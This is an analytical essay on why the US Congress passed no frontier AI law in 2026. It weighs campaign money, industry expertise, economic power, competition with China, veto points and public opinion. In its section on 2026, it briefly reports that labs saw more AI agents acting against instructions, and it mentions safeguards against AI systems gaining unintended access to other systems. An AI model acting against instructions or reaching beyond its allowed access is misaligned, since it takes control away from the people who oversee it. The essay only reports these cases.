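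The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First, which favours regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his behalf. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

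Neither network did well in November either. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, followed their money in the most competitive races, including these four:

| Race | Backed by Leading the Future | Backed by Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million with a linked group | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts |
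| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | – | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |

A super PAC can raise its published win rate by backing candidates who are sure to win, which can hide results like these. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 of its safe races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side, but most of the total was crypto money.

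A super PAC may influence Congress even when it loses elections, though, if members fear that it will spend against them. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in late October, after spending only $7.4 million on the general election. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, and counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leading figures to political groups. The organisation campaigns for tighter limits on election spending, and its total includes money for groups that favour regulation. There is little public record of members' fear, so it is hard to tell how many dropped a bill because of it.

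The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Leading the Future started in August 2025, so it can't explain why Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024. Companies also lobby more when they expect regulation, so rising spending may be partly a response to the bills rather than the reason they fail. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

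### Relying on the industry's knowledge

An industry can capture its regulators through expertise as well as money. Few people outside the labs know how to train or test a frontier model, so officials get much of their information from the companies they might regulate. Over time they may come to see the problems as those companies do. If so, ideas the labs dislike would tend to disappear before anyone writes them into a bill.

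The best quantitative evidence comes from congressional hearings. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, while industry's share rose from 13% to 37% and academia's fell to 15%. The growth in industry's share is less certain than the growth in the total, because 13% of five witnesses is less than one person. That figure must come from another year or a longer period.

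*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture happens. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews help identify the channels of influence, but they record what experts believe and do not measure how much policy changed as a result.

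Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). One has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked to cause this shift. The congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX came close to meeting this standard, because it found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The witness figures show only that AI companies had the opportunity to influence Congress.

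Congress has not simply followed industry witnesses, whose advice has changed over time. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. Two years later he told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026, according to Roll Call, warnings from the industry led many lawmakers to call for guardrails.

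Congress's dependence on the companies for technical expertise is still a weakness. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members independent technical advice. If a lab tells a committee that a test is unworkable, the committee has no comparable staff to check the claim. It has to look elsewhere, and the people most likely to know often work for another lab.

### Growth, share prices and data centres

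A company can influence the government without lobbying. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in market economies. Officials need companies to invest and hire because voters punish governments for unemployment. They cannot order companies to do this, so they have to offer attractive conditions. In a 1982 essay, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom added that the punishment for unwelcome policies is automatic, because each company responds by investing less, without having to threaten anyone.

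This structural power is likely to make officials more cautious about regulating AI as it becomes more important to the economy. The effect should be strongest for rules that would reduce investment, such as limits on training, and weakest for rules that cost companies little, such as reporting requirements.

AI's share of recent growth has been large, although estimates vary with the method. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without them, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. In September 2025, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the S&P 500 share index's returns since ChatGPT came out.

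Furman's 92% probably overstates how much the country would lose without AI. His category includes ordinary office computers and software. He also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other investment, perhaps enough to replace about half of the lost growth. Spending on imports also doesn't add directly to American output. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of that goes on chips and equipment made abroad, the project directly adds only $40 billion.

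The government relies heavily on private money for AI. According to Stanford HAI, federal AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put 14 times that amount into American AI companies in 2025. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at valuations close to $1 trillion each. If pension funds buy those shares, many more voters will have a financial interest in the labs.

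California offers some evidence for Lindblom's argument. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not restrict what labs may build.

But federal officials have seriously hurt AI companies when they wanted to. The licence requirement for H20 chips in April 2025 led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline. Anthropic raised a huge funding round in May 2026, months after SB 53 took effect, so disclosure rules evidently don't scare investors away. Structural power might explain why Congress avoids limits on training, but not why it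 has failed to pass a national version of SB 53.

### The argument from China

The China argument concerns national security as well as growth. If American labs have to slow down and Chinese labs do not, China could take the lead in a technology with military uses. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call. He thought companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to.

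Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which most of the leading bills do not contain. The bills' effect on the American lead depends on whether they delay releases or slow research. Suppose American labs lead by four months, roughly the gap between closed and open models in early 2026. A testing rule that delayed every release by one month would reduce the lead customers see to three months. The delay would not grow from year to year, and the labs could keep working on their next models while they waited.

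A rule that slowed research would do more damage over time. If American progress slowed by 10% and Chinese progress did not, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in a little over three years. In practice the lead would probably last longer, because Chinese labs learn from American models, partly through distillation, and slower American progress would give them less to copy.

There is little evidence on how safety rules affect a country's position in AI. American labs have stayed ahead since SB 53 took effect, but that law requires so little that it is a weak test. Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public chatbots with the government, and in 2025 it made labels on AI-generated content compulsory. Chinese labs became more competitive during those years, so regulation clearly did not prevent rapid progress. However, the registration rules are largely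 about political content, so China's experience doesn't show that safety testing places little burden on labs.

The Trump administration has treated the US lead in AI as more fragile in some policies than in others. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which could help Chinese labs more directly than a US reporting requirement would. Trump also said "we're leading by a lot" while promising not to limit AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*), though a large lead would leave more room for safety rules.

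A mutually verifiable agreement with China would answer the objection that only American labs would slow down. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He may doubt that China would comply, which is a serious difficulty. Still, an administration whose main worry about regulation was Chinese competition would have a strong reason to explore such an agreement.

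### Obstacles in Congress, the courts and agencies

Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law in the years before Chinese AI was a serious concern, which suggests a more general problem. A federal bill usually has to get through a House committee, the House, a Senate committee and the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and then the president has to sign it. Political scientists call these stages veto points. If a bill had a 60% chance at each of the five, independently of the others, its chance of becoming law would be:

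0.6⁵ = 8%

The stages are not independent, because a bill with broad support tends to do well at all of them. But the calculation shows how a policy can be fairly popular at every stage and still usually fail. State legislatures have similar stages, but in California, Democrats control both chambers and the senate has no 60-vote rule.

Responsibility for frontier AI is also split among several committees and departments. The leading bills would give new powers to the Departments of Energy, Commerce and, for shutdowns, Homeland Security. Supporters of regulation therefore have to settle disputes over jurisdiction as well as safety. By October, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight, members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm.

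Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were still working on their bill in September, but Roll Call reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light approach and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were separately pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

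A compromise can also lose support on both sides. The Obernolte-Trahan draft faced opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. State laws make agreement harder. A Democrat who likes California's law may prefer no federal law to one that overrides it, while many companies see little reason to accept federal duties that don't replace state ones.

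Courts have made it harder for agencies to act without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency that used an old consumer law to license AI models would probably lose in court. Courts still give the executive more discretion on national security, as the ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic showed, so officials have a reason to treat AI policy as a security matter.

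Agencies also lose experienced people to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), later joined Anthropic. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. Such moves take contacts and expertise out of government, and an official who hopes for a similar job may hesitate to offend a future employer. Hiring from the labs could help regulators, but the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI after four days.

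Congress can overcome these obstacles. The Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, had the support of the president and the leaders of both parties. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and became law in May 2025. Veto points also helped stop Congress from banning state AI regulation that year. They explain well why a divided Congress leaves the law as it is, but they do not explain why its members are divided.

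### Restraint as a deliberate policy

Some of the people who could block a law do not want one. Trump promised in September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The same day, he and the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

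A serious argument for restraint is that early rules are likely to be wrong. California's SB 53 gives this argument some support, because it misses efficient models and did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Such mistakes can be harmful if Congress is slow to correct them.

Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and has an even chance of being useless. If it works, it prevents $10 billion of harm a year, and after one year everyone will know whether it does. Acting now brings an expected gain in the first year of:

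0.5 × $10 billion − $2 billion = $3 billion

If Congress can repeal a useless rule after a year, it should act now. But if the rule would stay in force for another nine years, there is an even chance of wasting a further $18 billion, an expected loss of $9 billion, and waiting would be better by $6 billion. This is a real concern in the United States, where the obstacles to passing a law also make it hard to repeal, but an expiry date would largely solve it. The case for waiting is also weaker if the harm might be irreversible, because Congress could not undo it after learning that the rule would have prevented it.

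Rules can also entrench large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a start-up earning $100 million and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. This is a good argument against licensing every developer, but it is weaker against SB 53, whose most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Advocates of restraint also argue that new rules would duplicate existing law. Some consumer protection rules may do so, but a requirement to test models before release would not.

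A restrained approach can still include federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for light rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. He sees the threat of a presidential veto as an opportunity to pass such rules instead of stricter ones.

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. He was arguing for giving one person discretion rather than for limited government, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models is more consistent with that than with a principle of restraint. Trump deliberately chose not to have general rules, but his administration kept the power to intervene against particular companies, which is one of the things critics of heavy regulation usually fear.

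### What the public and the labs want

The public is concerned about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails. Newsweek reports that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% opposed AI data centres in their own area.

Public concern has so far had more effect on data centres than on frontier models. Anger about data centres helped Democrats win some races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Residents can see a data centre and vote against it, but very few people know whether a lab skipped a safety test. Polls about guardrails in general also rarely measure what people would give up for them. A member of Congress can therefore agree with 91% of the public and still do nothing about frontier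 models, at little electoral risk.

The industry is also divided. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53. According to Rugaber and colleagues, by September 2026 Amodei, Musk and Altman were all calling for caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger.

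Labs have often been less enthusiastic about specific bills than about regulation in general. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and its president later became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Anthropic has been more consistent, but it too asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and most penalties for unsafe conduct that had not yet caused harm. After they made many of the changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

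These disagreements among the labs should make regulation easier, because a legislator can find a large lab to support almost any moderate proposal. They also make some bills harder to pass, because each lab can ask for the version that suits its own business. The disagreements and the race between the two super PAC networks are strong evidence that a united industry has not simply bought its way out of regulation.

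### The changes of 2026

Republicans became divided over AI regulation during 2026. In May 2025 most House Republicans had voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. By September 2026 Thune and Cruz were drafting a bill that included a power to block dangerous models, and Hawley wanted compulsory testing. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of AI dangers as a "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Trump and Johnson still opposed federal restrictions. In mid-September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called a consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

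Democrats were split in June over whether to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules, but days after the November elections they were planning many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expected stiff opposition from the administration.

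Campaign money explains these changes poorly, since the richest network spent the year promoting light regulation while members of both parties moved toward stricter rules. Structural power explains them little better, because record investment in AI in 2026 should have made senators more cautious about regulating. The China argument cannot explain the split among Republicans, because Thune and Johnson face the same foreign rival. Nor does it easily explain why interest in safety rules grew after Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the American lead in July.

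Public anger and alarming incidents better fit the timing of lawmakers' shift towards regulation. Labs reported more cases of AI agents acting against instructions, some of their leaders asked for a slowdown, and voters turned against data centres. Industry experts did influence lawmakers, but in September they pushed many of them towards regulation. The shift produced no law in 2026 largely because Trump and Johnson preferred restraint. Johnson's party controlled the House agenda, and Trump could veto a bill.

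The next Congress will better test what has held back federal regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January, giving them more power over investigations, spending negotiations and the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). If Republican leaders were the main obstacle in the House, a frontier AI bill should pass there fairly soon. If the bill then fails in the Senate or after reaching the president, the likely reasons will be veto points and Trump's opposition. But if Democrats weaken their own bills in committee, where Republicans will be unable to block them, the industry's money, expertise and economic importance will look much more powerful than they did in 2026.
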